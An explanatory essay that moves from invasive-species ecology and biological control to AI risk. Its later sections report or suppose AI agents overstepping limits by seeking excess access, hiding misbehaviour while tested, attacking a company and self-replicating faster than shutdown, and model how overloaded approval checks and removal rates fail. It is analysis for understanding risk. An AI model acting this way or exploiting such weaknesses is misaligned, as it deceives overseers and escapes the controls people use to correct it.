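where *N* and *I* are the numbers of native and invading plants. Enemies cause the same yearly loss per plant, *h*, in both species, and *h* rises in proportion to the number of enemies. The enemies multiply if there are more than 200 plants in total to eat, and decline if there are fewer.

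Before the invasion, the native settles at 200 plants, where each plant's growth of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 equals its loss. When a few invaders arrive, they grow at almost 1.0 and lose only 0.16, so they multiply quickly. With more plants to eat, the enemies multiply too. Once the loss, *h*, passes 0.2, the native declines however few plants are left, because 0.2 is the fastest it can grow. The invader can withstand a loss of up to 0.6 and still number 200 plants.

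| Situation | Native plants | Invading plants | Yearly loss to enemies per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plants, no enemies | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Native and enemies, before the invasion | 200 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Long after the invasion, with enemies | 0 | 200 | 0.60 |

The two plants can live together without enemies, and the native can live with the enemies without the invader, but it cannot survive both at once. It disappears with these numbers, whereas in Dickie and colleagues' version its population falls steeply. At the end there are almost four times as many enemies, and the invader is the only plant left, even though the enemies cause the same loss per plant in both species.

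The enemies harm the invader too, which has 200 plants with them and would have 500 without them. It gains only relative to the native, and this gain turns into more plants only if the two also compete for something, such as light, that the native's decline frees up. If the enemies caused less than a third as much loss per plant in the native as in the invader, the native would survive, since a third of 0.6 is 0.2.

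Some experiments fit this account. *Asymmetric sharing of generalist pathogens between exotic and native plants* (2024) used DNA sequencing to identify probable pathogens on the roots of plants in mixed communities. The introduced plants outperformed the natives despite carrying relatively more generalist pathogens. The natives also competed less well where the two groups shared a larger proportion of their pathogens. This is a correlation, so the pathogens may not have weakened the natives. In an eight-year field experiment described by Li and colleagues, insects helped invasive Canada goldenrod by eating mainly its native competitors.

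An invader may also collect pathogens that do it little harm. *Eco-evolutionary shifts in interactions* (2026) compared populations of horseweed (*Conyza canadensis*) from its native and introduced ranges. Plants from the introduced range gathered more pathogens in the soil around their roots, yet performed better. Journal of Ecology Blog's *A global invasion and divergence in plant-pathogen interactions* (2026) adds that the pathogens did not build up inside the roots. These pathogens also suppressed sibling plants less than those from native populations did.

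The best evidence against spillover comes from an experiment with 160 plant communities in New Zealand. Three of the five scientists who ran it, Dickie, Allen and Waller, are also among the researchers who propose spillover. The team grew eight species in each large pot, covered the pots with mesh and added plant-eating invertebrates to half of them, as described in *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth* (Allen, Waller and colleagues, 2021). Each herbivore species reached 72% more biomass on introduced plants than on natives. Introduced plants had 14 times as much potential to affect their neighbours through shared herbivores.

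But Allen and colleagues found no sign of this effect on the neighbours. With added herbivores, the introduced plants weighed 31% less, while the natives weighed about the same. On average, an introduced plant weighed 5.7 times as much as a native one without herbivores and 3.8 times as much with them. These ratios are uncertain because plant weights varied so much, but the ratio fell when herbivores were added, whereas the model predicted a rise. Allen and colleagues concluded that fast growth made the introduced plants dominant and that generalist invertebrates probably matter little. Their experiment did not cover root diseases or effects that build up over many years, so spillover could still matter in those cases.

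A shared enemy can favour a native species over an invader. *Despite spillover, a shared pathogen promotes native plant persistence* used field data from Utah to model a pathogen that attacks both invasive cheatgrass and squirreltail, a native grass. Cheatgrass tolerates the pathogen better, but squirreltail is much less likely to catch it, and its long-lived adults keep the population going when seeds die. The pathogen therefore probably slightly helps squirreltail and slightly harms cheatgrass. An invader's fast growth is not enough to predict which species a shared enemy will harm more.

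### Prickly pear and a moth from Argentina

In *biological control*, people introduce an enemy to hold down a pest. If a species spread because it lost its enemies, giving one back should reduce its numbers. Xirocostas and colleagues point out that the plants with the most enemy release should in theory be the best targets.

The most famous success was against the common prickly pear (*Opuntia stricta*), a cactus that settlers in eastern Australia planted for hedges in the 19th century. It covered about 4 million hectares by 1900 and 24 million by 1925. On about half of that land, it was so dense that farmers could not use the ground. Digging it up or poisoning it often cost more than the land was worth.

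In 1912 an Australian commission began searching other countries for the cactus's enemies. One candidate was *Cactoblastis cactorum*, an Argentine moth whose caterpillars tunnel through cactus pads in groups and let in rot. The first attempt to breed it in Australia failed. In 1925 scientists brought in a second batch of about 3,000 eggs, and they began releases the next year. By the early 1930s field workers had distributed more than two billion eggs, and most of the dense cactus stands had collapsed.

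Moth numbers then crashed for lack of food, and the cactus grew back in places, but the moths multiplied again and destroyed most of the new growth. Both species have since survived at low density in much of the region. The moth regulates the cactus in the sense defined in the first section, because losses rise when the cactus becomes common. Without the moth, the land could support far more cactus.

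The success is weaker evidence for enemy release than it seems. This cactus comes from the south-eastern United States, the Caribbean and the Gulf coast of Mexico, where the moth did not live, so the moth was not one of the enemies that the cactus had left behind. Its success shows that an enemy can control the cactus in Australia, but not that the cactus invaded because it had lost one. The moth may have benefited from enemy release too, since biologists rear such insects in quarantine to keep out their parasites and diseases.

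### The rabbit virus

Myxoma virus, which Australian scientists released against rabbits in 1950, was also new to its target. It comes from a South American relative of the rabbit, in which it usually causes only a small lump in the skin. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, a disease that brings swellings all over the body and was at first almost always fatal. The first field trials seemed to fail, but late in 1950 mosquitoes carried the virus along the rivers of south-eastern Australia. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, the first outbreak killed an estimated 99.8% of infected rabbits.

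Milder strains appeared within a few years. Frank Fenner, an Australian virologist, and his colleagues tested field samples on laboratory rabbits with no inherited resistance. The most common strains soon killed 70% to 95% of these rabbits, down from more than 99%.

Strains of middling severity spread best because of how mosquitoes carry the virus. Mosquitoes pick it up on their mouthparts when they bite through infected skin. The original strain killed a rabbit in less than two weeks, which left mosquitoes only a few days to pick it up. A rabbit with a milder strain often lived for 17 to 28 days and passed the virus to more mosquitoes. The mildest strains spread less well because they put less virus into the skin and rabbits recovered from them sooner.

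Rabbits were evolving too. Fenner and his colleagues caught young rabbits at Lake Urana after successive outbreaks and infected them with the same moderately severe strain each time. It killed about 90% of rabbits from populations that had never been exposed to the disease, but only about 26% of those whose ancestors had survived seven outbreaks.

The table shows how much difference these two changes could make. It assumes that every rabbit catches the virus and that the survivors multiply at a net growth rate of about 1.5, as Austin's rabbits did in their first years.

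| Virus and rabbits | Share of infected rabbits that die | Survivors per 1,000 | Time to return to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original virus, no resistance | 99.8% | 2 | 4.1 years |
| Milder virus, no resistance | 90% | 100 | 1.5 years |
| Milder virus, after seven outbreaks | 26% | 740 | About 10 weeks |

The virus did not just keep getting milder. In 2017 Peter Kerr and colleagues reported infecting laboratory rabbits with Australian viruses from the 1990s. Some of these viruses caused a disease that Fenner had not seen, in which the immune system collapsed and bacteria overwhelmed the animal, often without the usual swellings. This probably happened because resistant rabbits cleared the milder strains too quickly, which favoured viruses that suppress the immune system more strongly. In wild rabbits, the virus and the resistance partly cancelled each other out.

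Rabbit numbers partly recovered, and Australian scientists began testing another virus, which causes rabbit haemorrhagic disease. It escaped from an island test site in 1995 and killed most rabbits in many dry areas. Rabbits evolved some resistance to this virus too. In the 2010s, a related virus that nobody had deliberately released appeared in Australia and could infect many rabbits that were immune to the older one.

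### How often biological control works

The releases against prickly pear and rabbits are famous because they worked so well. In a 2018 review, Mark Schwarzländer and colleagues counted 1,555 releases of 468 species of insects and other enemies against 175 weeds. The enemy established in 63% of releases, and 66% of the weeds came under at least some control, which can mean anything from a modest reduction to near-disappearance. According to Xirocostas and colleagues, a 2005 meta-analysis found that biological control can reduce weeds' biomass and reproduction by over 80%. But scientists are more likely to measure such effects where an enemy has established and seems to be working.

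Insect pests have been harder to control. A 2016 review by Matthew Cock and colleagues covered 6,158 introductions of insects against other insects. The introduced insect became established in about a third of these cases and controlled the pest satisfactorily in 10%. People often tried several enemies on the same pest, so the share of pests controlled was higher, at 172 of 588, or 29%.

We cannot infer from these rates how many invasions enemy release caused. Control can fail because the new enemy does poorly in the climate or is eaten, even if the pest did spread for lack of enemies. It can also succeed when lost enemies had little to do with the invasion, as may have happened with prickly pear. Stronger evidence would come from bringing in an enemy already shown to limit the species at home, and measuring whether the population falls to a similar level.

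### Enemies that attacked the wrong species

A specialist enemy is a *tuned countermeasure*, a check that evolution or design has fitted to one behaviour. The fit matters because an introduced enemy can become an invader itself, as the cane toad did. In 1955, officials in Hawaii released the rosy wolfsnail, a predator from the south-eastern United States, to control the giant African snail. People later took it to other Pacific islands. It also ate native snails, and on Moorea in French Polynesia it wiped out every native *Partula* tree snail in the wild within about ten years.

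Even a specialist enemy may attack species it wasn't meant to control. *Cactoblastis* attacks many kinds of prickly pear. This did no harm in Australia because the continent has no native cacti. But after people released it in the Caribbean in 1957, it spread through the islands and by 1989 had reached Florida, where it attacks native cacti, including rare ones. In the late 1960s, biologists released a European weevil in North America to control nodding thistle, but it also ate the seeds of native thistles. Tests before the release had shown that it could feed on related thistles, but its backers expected it to prefer nodding thistle and put little value on the native species.

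Myxoma virus killed its target species, the rabbit, far beyond the area where it was meant to. In 1952 a French landowner, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, infected two rabbits to clear his estate. The virus escaped and killed most of the wild rabbits in France within a few years. It then spread to Spain and Portugal, where rabbits are native and the Iberian lynx depends on them. In 2018 a descendant of the virus that had acquired new genes began to kill large numbers of Iberian hares.

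Serious damage of this kind is rare, at least in weed control. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, a 2014 review, found that more than 99% of 512 released agents had done no known significant harm to other plants. The moth and the thistle weevil caused the worst of the known damage, and the reviewers thought that regulators would no longer approve either. Biologists now usually test a candidate in quarantine on many plants related to the weed and reject it if it thrives on valued ones. But few people look for small declines in obscure native plants, so the true rate of harm is probably somewhat higher. Spillover is another reason for caution with generalists, since a fast-growing weed could raise their numbers and expose slower-growing neighbours to heavier attack.

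### How long control takes and how long it lasts

A pest keeps spreading while people look for a specialist enemy. About 20 years passed between the start of the search for the cactus's enemies and the collapse of most dense stands. Even at a net growth rate of 0.1 per year, a population with enough food and space becomes more than seven times as large in 20 years. Hawkes suggests that the early period of an invasion may offer a chance to eradicate the pest. People can remove a small population by hand, without a specialist enemy, but they have to notice it first.

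Control can also weaken as the pest adapts. In the 1990s, New Zealand scientists released a parasitic wasp to control the Argentine stem weevil, a pasture pest. Using 21 years of field data, Federico Tomasetto and colleagues reported in 2017 that the wasp's parasitism rate had fallen by 44%. The decline began about seven years, or 14 weevil generations, after the wasp's introduction. The weevil reproduces sexually, but the wasp reproduces without mating, so its offspring vary much less. The weevil could therefore probably evolve faster.

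Prickly pear has remained under control in most of Australia for about 90 years. One possible reason is that the cactus often spreads when pads break off and take root. The new plants are copies of the old one, so natural selection has less variation to act on. A defence against caterpillars that hollow out the whole plant is also harder to evolve than one against a virus that some rabbits survive. Both the moth and the virus looked like complete successes in their first ten years, so nobody could safely have predicted this difference from the early results.

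## What exactly is claimed when AI is compared to an invasive species?

People who compare AI to an invasive species usually mean one of three things. Some mean that AI systems will take over people's roles, as some introduced species displace native ones. Others mean that competition will favour the AI systems that spread most effectively, even at people's expense. The third claim is that habits AI systems learn in training will escape the checks on them once the systems work in offices, courts and markets. Only this third claim resembles enemy release. Evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for another, because a company could replace all its clerks with AI systems that stay under control, and a habit could run out of control without anyone losing their job.

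### Competition for human roles

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) discuss invasive species when they ask whether people could reach a lasting agreement with *AI agents*. These are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as a browser, to complete a task. The paper is about future agents that are more capable than any human and act to preserve themselves. Agreements between human groups tend to last if both sides benefit or if neither could be sure of winning a conflict. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that predators are similarly restrained because predators depend on their prey. But they consider invasive species "a more apt analogy", because predators and prey live in different ways, while developers design AI systems to do what people do. A native species that meets a much stronger competitor tends to end up with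 a smaller role, if it survives.

The restraint on predators is weaker than this suggests. The brown tree snake could wipe out most of Guam's forest birds because it had other prey. But the example supports the broader point that a powerful newcomer has a reason to spare others only as long as it depends on them.

This claim is about competitive strength rather than missing enemies. It could hold even if every check from training still applied in the workplace, provided AI systems did the work better or more cheaply. But losing a role usually harms people less than losing food or space harms a native species. Machines have taken over many jobs without threatening human survival. The argument therefore requires AI agents that also compete with people for power or resources. Bengio and colleagues expect such competition because staying in operation and gaining control help an agent pursue almost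 any goal.

### Selection for systems that spread

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Fox News Digital that "in the long run, AIs could be thought of as an invasive species", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *In Darwinian twist, AI could go Terminator and gain upper hand* (2023). He meant that the market would select the fittest AI systems.

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection could act on AI agents. Natural selection needs individuals that differ, later generations that resemble earlier ones, and variants that spread at different rates, but it doesn't need DNA. AI agents could easily meet these conditions, because companies will use different agents, build new ones from old ones, and copy whichever designs succeed.

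Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so it will tend to do better and more companies will copy it. Hendrycks calls traits like this willingness to break the law selfish because they help a design spread at others' expense. An agent can have such traits without selfish intent, just as a liver fluke has no plan to reach a grazing animal's liver when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where the animal is likely to swallow them both.

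In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Chassang (2026) models how quickly this kind of selection could work. AI farmers grow hops or barley and trade with each other to brew beer. Each farmer decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in acquiring more farms. If most farmers give away half their beer, a selfish farmer who keeps everything expands twice as fast. If one farmer in 100 is selfish at the start, selfish farmers would on average be in the majority by the time all the farms had changed hands seven times.

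Farmers can resist by refusing to trade with anyone selfish. A lone selfish farmer then finds no partner and brews nothing. If the others still give away half their beer, Chassang's formula implies that selfish farmers tend to decline below a third of the population and to take over above it, which resembles a strong Allee effect.

Chassang also ran simulations in which a language model made the decisions for 100 farms, following written principles that changed between rounds. The most successful set of principles included a rule to relax demands when sharing became rare. Humans received 33% of the beer under this set, compared with 22% and 27% under two less flexible sets, but sharing declined over time under all three.

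The result depends on the assumption that serving humans slows an agent's expansion. Companies now mostly expand the use of agents that customers find useful, and Hendrycks himself lists usefulness among the traits that help AI systems spread. Selection works against people's interests only where an agent can spread faster by serving them less, for example by merely appearing useful. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich find Hendrycks's argument "not compelling as it stands".

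Hendrycks's claim also differs from enemy release because he predicts that AI systems will change. In that respect, his claim is more like the cane toads' acceleration than the spread of Austin's rabbits.

The comparison also depends on whether AI systems themselves are spreading or only their habits. *Modelling the Threat from AI* warns that machines that sought energy and reproduced could become invasive without being especially intelligent, but it says today's systems pursue only the goals people assign them. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chassang finds no suggestion in reports on the attack that the agents made full copies of themselves. Instead, ideas and techniques spread between them through a shared message board. A habit could likewise spread through an institution while the number of agents stayed the same.

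### Habits that escape their checks

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an early argument about lost checks in *What failure looks like* (2019). He describes patterns that tend to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. These patterns can come to dominate a large system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". Thellung explained the spread of introduced plants in much the same way.

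But the AI systems that worry Christiano most make plans rather than follow simple heuristics. They understand the world well enough to see that good performance in training will earn them influence later, so they might behave well while people are testing them and stop once they no longer need to. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly treats AI systems that want influence after their release as a substantially different threat from rote patterns of behaviour that developers did not intend, such as writing code that gives the expected answer only in a faulty test.

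The first half of Christiano's essay is closer to enemy release because it requires no such scheming. He expects AI systems to become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as a low number of reported crimes, even when these goals differ from what people want. For a while, people notice the problems and correct the measures, but this check fails once the systems become too complex for people to correct. The goals themselves, however, may have been poor from the start.

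More recent writers compare AI to invasive species directly. A 2025 post on a personal blog, *The Bitter Lesson of Mental Kudzu*, likens AI to "an invasive species set loose in a world with no natural checks", but does not explain which checks are missing. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses ecology more formally, deriving three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

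The closest recent version of this comparison comes from Bill Hilf, a former technology executive who chairs the board of the AI research institute Ai2. In an essay for the news site GeekWire, he writes that AI enters workplaces as invasive species enter ecosystems, through small, inconspicuous steps. Each use may be easy to defend, but nobody chose the combined result. He adds that the review and friction that kept earlier processes sound "were built for human speed".

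Hilf also describes how a species can lose a check on its numbers without moving to a new place. In the 18th century, fur traders nearly wiped out the sea otters of the Aleutian Islands. Without otters to eat them, sea urchins multiplied and destroyed the kelp forests. He worries that companies will similarly replace the employees who supply judgement and restraint before anyone has worked out how much depends on them.

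Hilf does not discuss habits from training or explain how their effects would compound. None of these writers sets out the full argument from enemy release, so the following version is a reconstruction.

### The argument in five steps

| Step | AI system in an institution | Introduced species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A habit paid in training | A way of feeding or breeding paid in the native range |
| 2 | Checks in training kept the habit tolerable | Enemies held the population down |
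| 3 | The institution lacks those checks, or has checks sized to human speed and cost | The old enemies stayed behind, and local ones cannot regulate the newcomer |
| 4 | The habit's results give it more scope | More survivors breed, so the population multiplies |
| 5 | The institution adapts too late | Enemies catch up after the species has spread |

Suppose an AI agent asks for access to another file or system whenever this might help with a task. Training strengthened this habit because asking was never penalized and sometimes allowed the agent to finish. Each training task took place in a small artificial office that the developers reset afterwards, so the agent lost any access it had gained before the next task began. The reset kept the habit tolerable, even if the developers added the reset only for convenience.

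As with enemy release, something must have limited the habit before the move, and the move must have removed that limit. If nothing in training restrained the agent's requests, the developers would have trained a bad habit and failed to notice it. That calls for better training and testing rather than for replacing a lost check.

A real office doesn't reset every evening. It may have other checks, but some work only because people are slow and their time is expensive. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) gives the example of scientific publishing. The effort of writing a paper used to limit how many papers reviewers had to read. AI agents can produce papers much faster, without any matching increase in careful review. Because nobody designed the effort of writing as a check, an institution may not realise that it has lost one.

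*Institutional AI* (2026) points out that human institutions rely on moral commitment, emotion and concern for reputation, as well as formal penalties, to restrain people. A clerk who asks for too much access may feel embarrassed or worry about what colleagues think, but an office cannot assume that such feelings will restrain an AI agent. Törnberg adds that people can copy or replace agents, which makes it harder for a bad reputation to follow an agent.

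The fourth step requires that success give the habit more room. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks imagines a chief executive who has an AI assistant draft emails and suggest purchases. It becomes better at this than the employees, so it gets "promoted". An agent carries its habits into each new role, whether or not they contributed to its success. In his longer paper, he also expects people to check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years of finding nothing to correct. The agent would then lose supervision as its scope grew.

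In the last step, the institution has to notice the habit and agree on a rule before the habit spreads too far. Christiano suspects that people may not respond on a large scale until they get a clear warning. If they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. He also argues that any "immune system" against influence-seeking AI has to know more than the AI it is meant to suppress. A simple habit should be easier to deal with, because it does not hide or adapt to the people looking for it.

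The argument applies only if all five steps hold for the same habit in the same institution. If each step held in 70% of the cases where the earlier ones did, all five would hold in about 17% of cases. Missing checks alone are also weak evidence that a habit will run away, because nearly every AI system loses some of its training checks when people start using it, just as nearly every introduced species loses some enemies, and most of the AI systems' habits may still be harmless.

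### An office with one clerk

A hypothetical office can illustrate how a check might stop containing a habit even if the habit itself doesn't change. Each week, the staff start 20 new tasks and make one access request per task. A clerk reads all 20 requests and approves 10%, or two.

The office then gives the work to an AI agent, which also makes one request per task and handles 200 tasks a week. The clerk has time to read only 50 of the requests and approves five. The office's software grants any request that nobody has rejected by Friday, so it grants the other 150, and the agent receives 155 approvals in total.

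Requests have increased tenfold, but approvals have increased more than 77-fold. If the clerk could read every request, there would be 20 approvals, so the other 135 are due to the overloaded check. The agent asks for no more per task than the staff did, so comparing only their requests would show the same habit.

Like the foxes in the first section, the clerk has a fixed limit and can remove at most 45 requests a week. That is 22.5% of 200 requests, but would be only 2.25% of 2,000.

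The Friday rule affects how many approvals the agent receives, but it doesn't change the agent's habit or the clerk's reading speed. If unread requests had to wait instead, the agent would receive only five approvals a week, and the backlog would grow by 150 requests each week. Work would slow down, and managers might be tempted to introduce automatic approval.

Even with automatic approval, the number of approvals jumps once rather than running away. The agent receives 155 in both the first week and the tenth. When a species suffers fewer losses, its population grows because the survivors breed. An approved request doesn't produce another unless something connects the two. For example, access to a new system could reveal more tasks that each require further access.

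Suppose each approval leads to *k* extra requests the following week. The clerk is already overloaded, so all the extra requests pass. The number of approvals each week is then 155 plus *k* times the previous week's number.

| Week | Approvals if *k* = 0 | Approvals if *k* = 0.5 | Approvals if *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| 2 | 155 | 233 | 388 |
| 5 | 155 | 300 | 2,044 |
| 10 | 155 | 310 | 17,566 |

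Approvals level off if *k* is below 1, but if it is above 1 they multiply until there is nothing left to request, much as a population grows until it runs out of food. If each approval led to extra requests every week instead of just once, any *k* above zero would cause runaway growth unless access expired.

With the original staff, the clerk would have kept the same tendency in check. Only a tenth of the extra requests would have succeeded, so approvals could multiply only if each led to more than ten further requests. At *k* = 1.5, approvals would have settled at about 2.4 a week.

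This stability has a limit. With *k* still at 1.5 and automatic approval in place, the staff's office normally receives about 24 requests a week. If more than 95 arrived in one week, enough would pass unread to make the next week's total even higher, and the requests would keep multiplying after the original cause had gone. Mountain pine beetle outbreaks may begin similarly.

A second clerk would raise this limit without removing it. A more durable check would grow with the number of requests. Törnberg proposes something like this for scientific papers by AI agents. The people or organisations that run the agents would earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers, so more submissions would require more reviewing. He warns that the system could reward superficial reviews, and scrutiny would then fall behind even if the number of reviews kept pace with the number of papers.

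## Can a population of AI agents grow faster than it is shut down?

A population of AI agents could in principle grow faster than it is shut down, if agents set up or recruit others faster than people remove them or they stop running for other reasons. No published case shows this happening outside an experiment, and nobody knows how capable or numerous the agents would have to be. This is the most literal form of the comparison with invasive species, because the agents themselves multiply, rather than the effects of a habit.

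### What counts as growth

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapt a standard population model to AI. They define a *unit* of the population as an active AI system that can help add more systems. A copied model file is not a unit, and neither is a hijacked computer, unless something running on it can take part in the next attempt to add systems. A controlling program and the helpers it directs count as one unit if they act as one system.

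New units can be fresh copies or existing AI systems that join the population. The population loses units when they use up their computing budget or lose access to a machine, or when somebody detects them and shuts them down.

Suppose first that the units work alone, and that each makes one attempt per round to add others. The model then needs three numbers:

- *q*, the chance that an attempt succeeds
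- κ (kappa), the average number of units that a success adds
- μ (mu), the share of existing units lost per round

The population changes by κ*q* − μ per unit per round, which is the net growth rate with additions in place of births. It grows if *q* exceeds μ/κ. For example, if every two successes add one unit on average (κ = 0.5) and 10% of units disappear each round (μ = 0.10), the break-even chance of success is 0.20. At these rates, whether the population grows depends only on how often individual units succeed. If they succeed 10% of the time, the population shrinks by 5% a round, whether it has 16 units or 10,000.

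### Why collaboration creates a threshold

Now suppose all the units work on one shared attempt per round, and a success adds κ new units for each existing one. A larger group can try more approaches, so its chance of success, *p*, rises with its size.

To work out how fast it rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through a branching series of choices. Each further step multiplies the work by a fixed factor, but it resolves only a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise fail. If the units divide the work efficiently, every doubling of the population therefore cuts the chance of failure by the same percentage. For a population of *N*, this gives

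*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

where *N*₀ is the size of a group that somebody has tested, *p*₀ is that group's chance of success, and β (beta) is the *collaboration gain*. The population stops shrinking and starts growing where *p* equals μ/κ, which happens at

critical size = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 units and finds a success rate of 0.10, while the break-even rate is 0.20. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so each doubling of the number of units cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 units. The table uses the values of κ and μ from above, which give the same break-even rate.

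| Units | Chance of success | Average additions per round | Average losses per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 7.8 | 10 |
| 463 | 20% | 46 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 111 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 1,408 | 1,000 |

This is a strong Allee effect, with collaborators in place of mates. The laboratory would see its 16 units dwindle and might conclude that the model was safe, even though 1,000 units of it would multiply.

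The agents would multiply slowly at first. A population of 1,000 grows by about 1% a round and takes about 47 rounds to double. That gives defenders plenty of time if a round lasts a week, but very little if it lasts a minute.

The figures are also averages, whereas a real group either succeeds or fails, so the threshold is a less safe limit than it appears from the formula. In this example, one success increases a group's size by half, so a group of 400 would have roughly a one in five chance of passing the threshold in a single round.

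### What stronger defences do

Defenders can raise the break-even rate by removing more units per round or by making each success less useful to the agents. In the next table, only the share of units lost changes.

| Units lost per round | Break-even chance of success | Critical size |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 16 |
| 7.5% | 0.15 | 82 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 463 |
| 12.5% | 0.25 | About 2,900 |
| 15% | 0.30 | About 21,000 |
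| 20% | 0.40 | About 1.7 million |
| 50% or more | 1 or more | None; no population can grow |

Doubling the losses from 10% to 20% raises the critical size more than 3,000-fold, because extra units help so little in this example that offsetting the added losses takes a huge number of them.

The same sensitivity makes enemy release possible. Without changing their behavior, a thousand agents would die out where 15% of them are removed per round and multiply where 10% are removed.

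The critical size falls as agents get better. If the tested group of 16 succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, it would fall from 463 to about 90. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to re-estimate the critical size for every new generation of models.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model. The figure of 463 comes from numbers chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured a threshold for any real AI system.

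The closest thing to a measurement of the collaboration gain comes from OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results from a test of exploiting known software flaws and got gains between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. Those gains would put the threshold in the example from about 1,800 units down to about 90. Each fit rests on three data points, and the test did not involve adding agents, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that their formula is not obviously wrong.

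Their model also assumes that the population loses the same share of its units at every size, so defenders do not adapt. But a large population may be easier to notice than a small one. In the example, each doubling of the population raises additions by at most 1.1 units per 100. If defenders respond to each doubling by removing another 1.1 units per 100, losses stay ahead of additions and the threshold disappears. Ecologists would call this response regulation.

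Defenders who can handle only a fixed number of cases, like the overloaded clerk in the previous section, have the opposite problem. If they remove 10% of the units each round, up to a maximum of 30, the critical size falls from 463 to about 317.

Another assumption is that resources are unlimited. Real agents would eventually run short of computers to use or other systems to recruit, much as rabbits run short of grass. Scarcity would limit the population's size, but would prevent growth altogether only if it took effect before the population reached the threshold.

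The assumption that a success adds units in proportion to the population may matter even more. It is reasonable if one discovery gives every unit a new opportunity. But if a success always added eight units, as it does for the group of 16, then 463 units would gain fewer than two per round on average and lose 46. Large populations would shrink faster than small ones, and growth would not begin at any size.

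Crawley and Tanaka test what happens if collaboration is less efficient. If coordination uses up part of the extra effort, the critical size in one version rises to about 1,714 units. If a bottleneck, such as a shared communication channel, makes the useful work level off, the critical size is about 550. In that case, no population can grow if the collaboration gain is below about 0.026. If units interfere with each other when there are too many of them, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 units. A threshold is therefore plausible under several kinds of collaboration, but it could be at almost any population size.

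Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers find it by running gradually larger groups of agents in controlled environments and measuring how success changes with group size. They call the tests *ecological red teaming* and the gradual increase *population pacing*. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

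Such tests would need many repetitions. With the example's numbers, doubling the group from 16 to 32 raises the success rate from 10% to 12.2%. Detecting that difference reliably, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 3,300 attempts at each size. Comparing 16 units with 256 would take only about 270 attempts at each size, although each attempt by the larger group would use more computing power. Developers would also have to estimate losses outside the laboratory, where they control neither the computers nor the defenders.

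### Can AI systems copy themselves?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on the individual skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 tasks that test these skills. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

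The models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. A model has to complete all the stages in sequence without anybody noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would have only about a 13% chance of completing them all. AISI simplified the tasks and judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. But these results are more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since.

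More recent experiments have tried to complete the whole process. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus by researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. The virus uses AI models to take over computers, then runs the models on those computers to find its next targets. Its copies therefore supply the computing power for their own spread, as units in Crawley and Tanaka's model would have to.

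In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published tests of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that small models can already do many of the steps of self-replication but make mistakes when they combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process in simplified tests. It reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials (DT Next, *Anthropic warns small AI models could soon replicate across smart devices*).

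Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They could then spread across cheap household devices, such as television boxes. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it has no central way to shut down copies on other people's devices.

Critics have questioned how much the tests show, because the simulated machines had no password protection and the model directing the process ran on a separate, more powerful server. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the objection that the process is not self-replication. The objection has some merit under Crawley and Tanaka's definition, because a copy counts as a unit only if it can help with the next attempt. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, Anthropic acknowledges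 that it has not shown a model spreading by itself between real household devices.

The tests are more informative about speed. Centrum.cz reports that a small model took 28 to 51 hours to get a copy working on such devices, and a larger one took 71 to 150 hours. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove about 21% of the copies each day to keep the number steady. If they removed none, one copy could become 133,000 in about 51 days.

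Anthropic estimates that this many copies would fit on a fleet of devices as large as Kimwolf, an existing network of hijacked machines. Together they would have at most about as much computing power as 40 specialised data-centre chips. Such a population would be hard to eradicate but not very powerful for its size.

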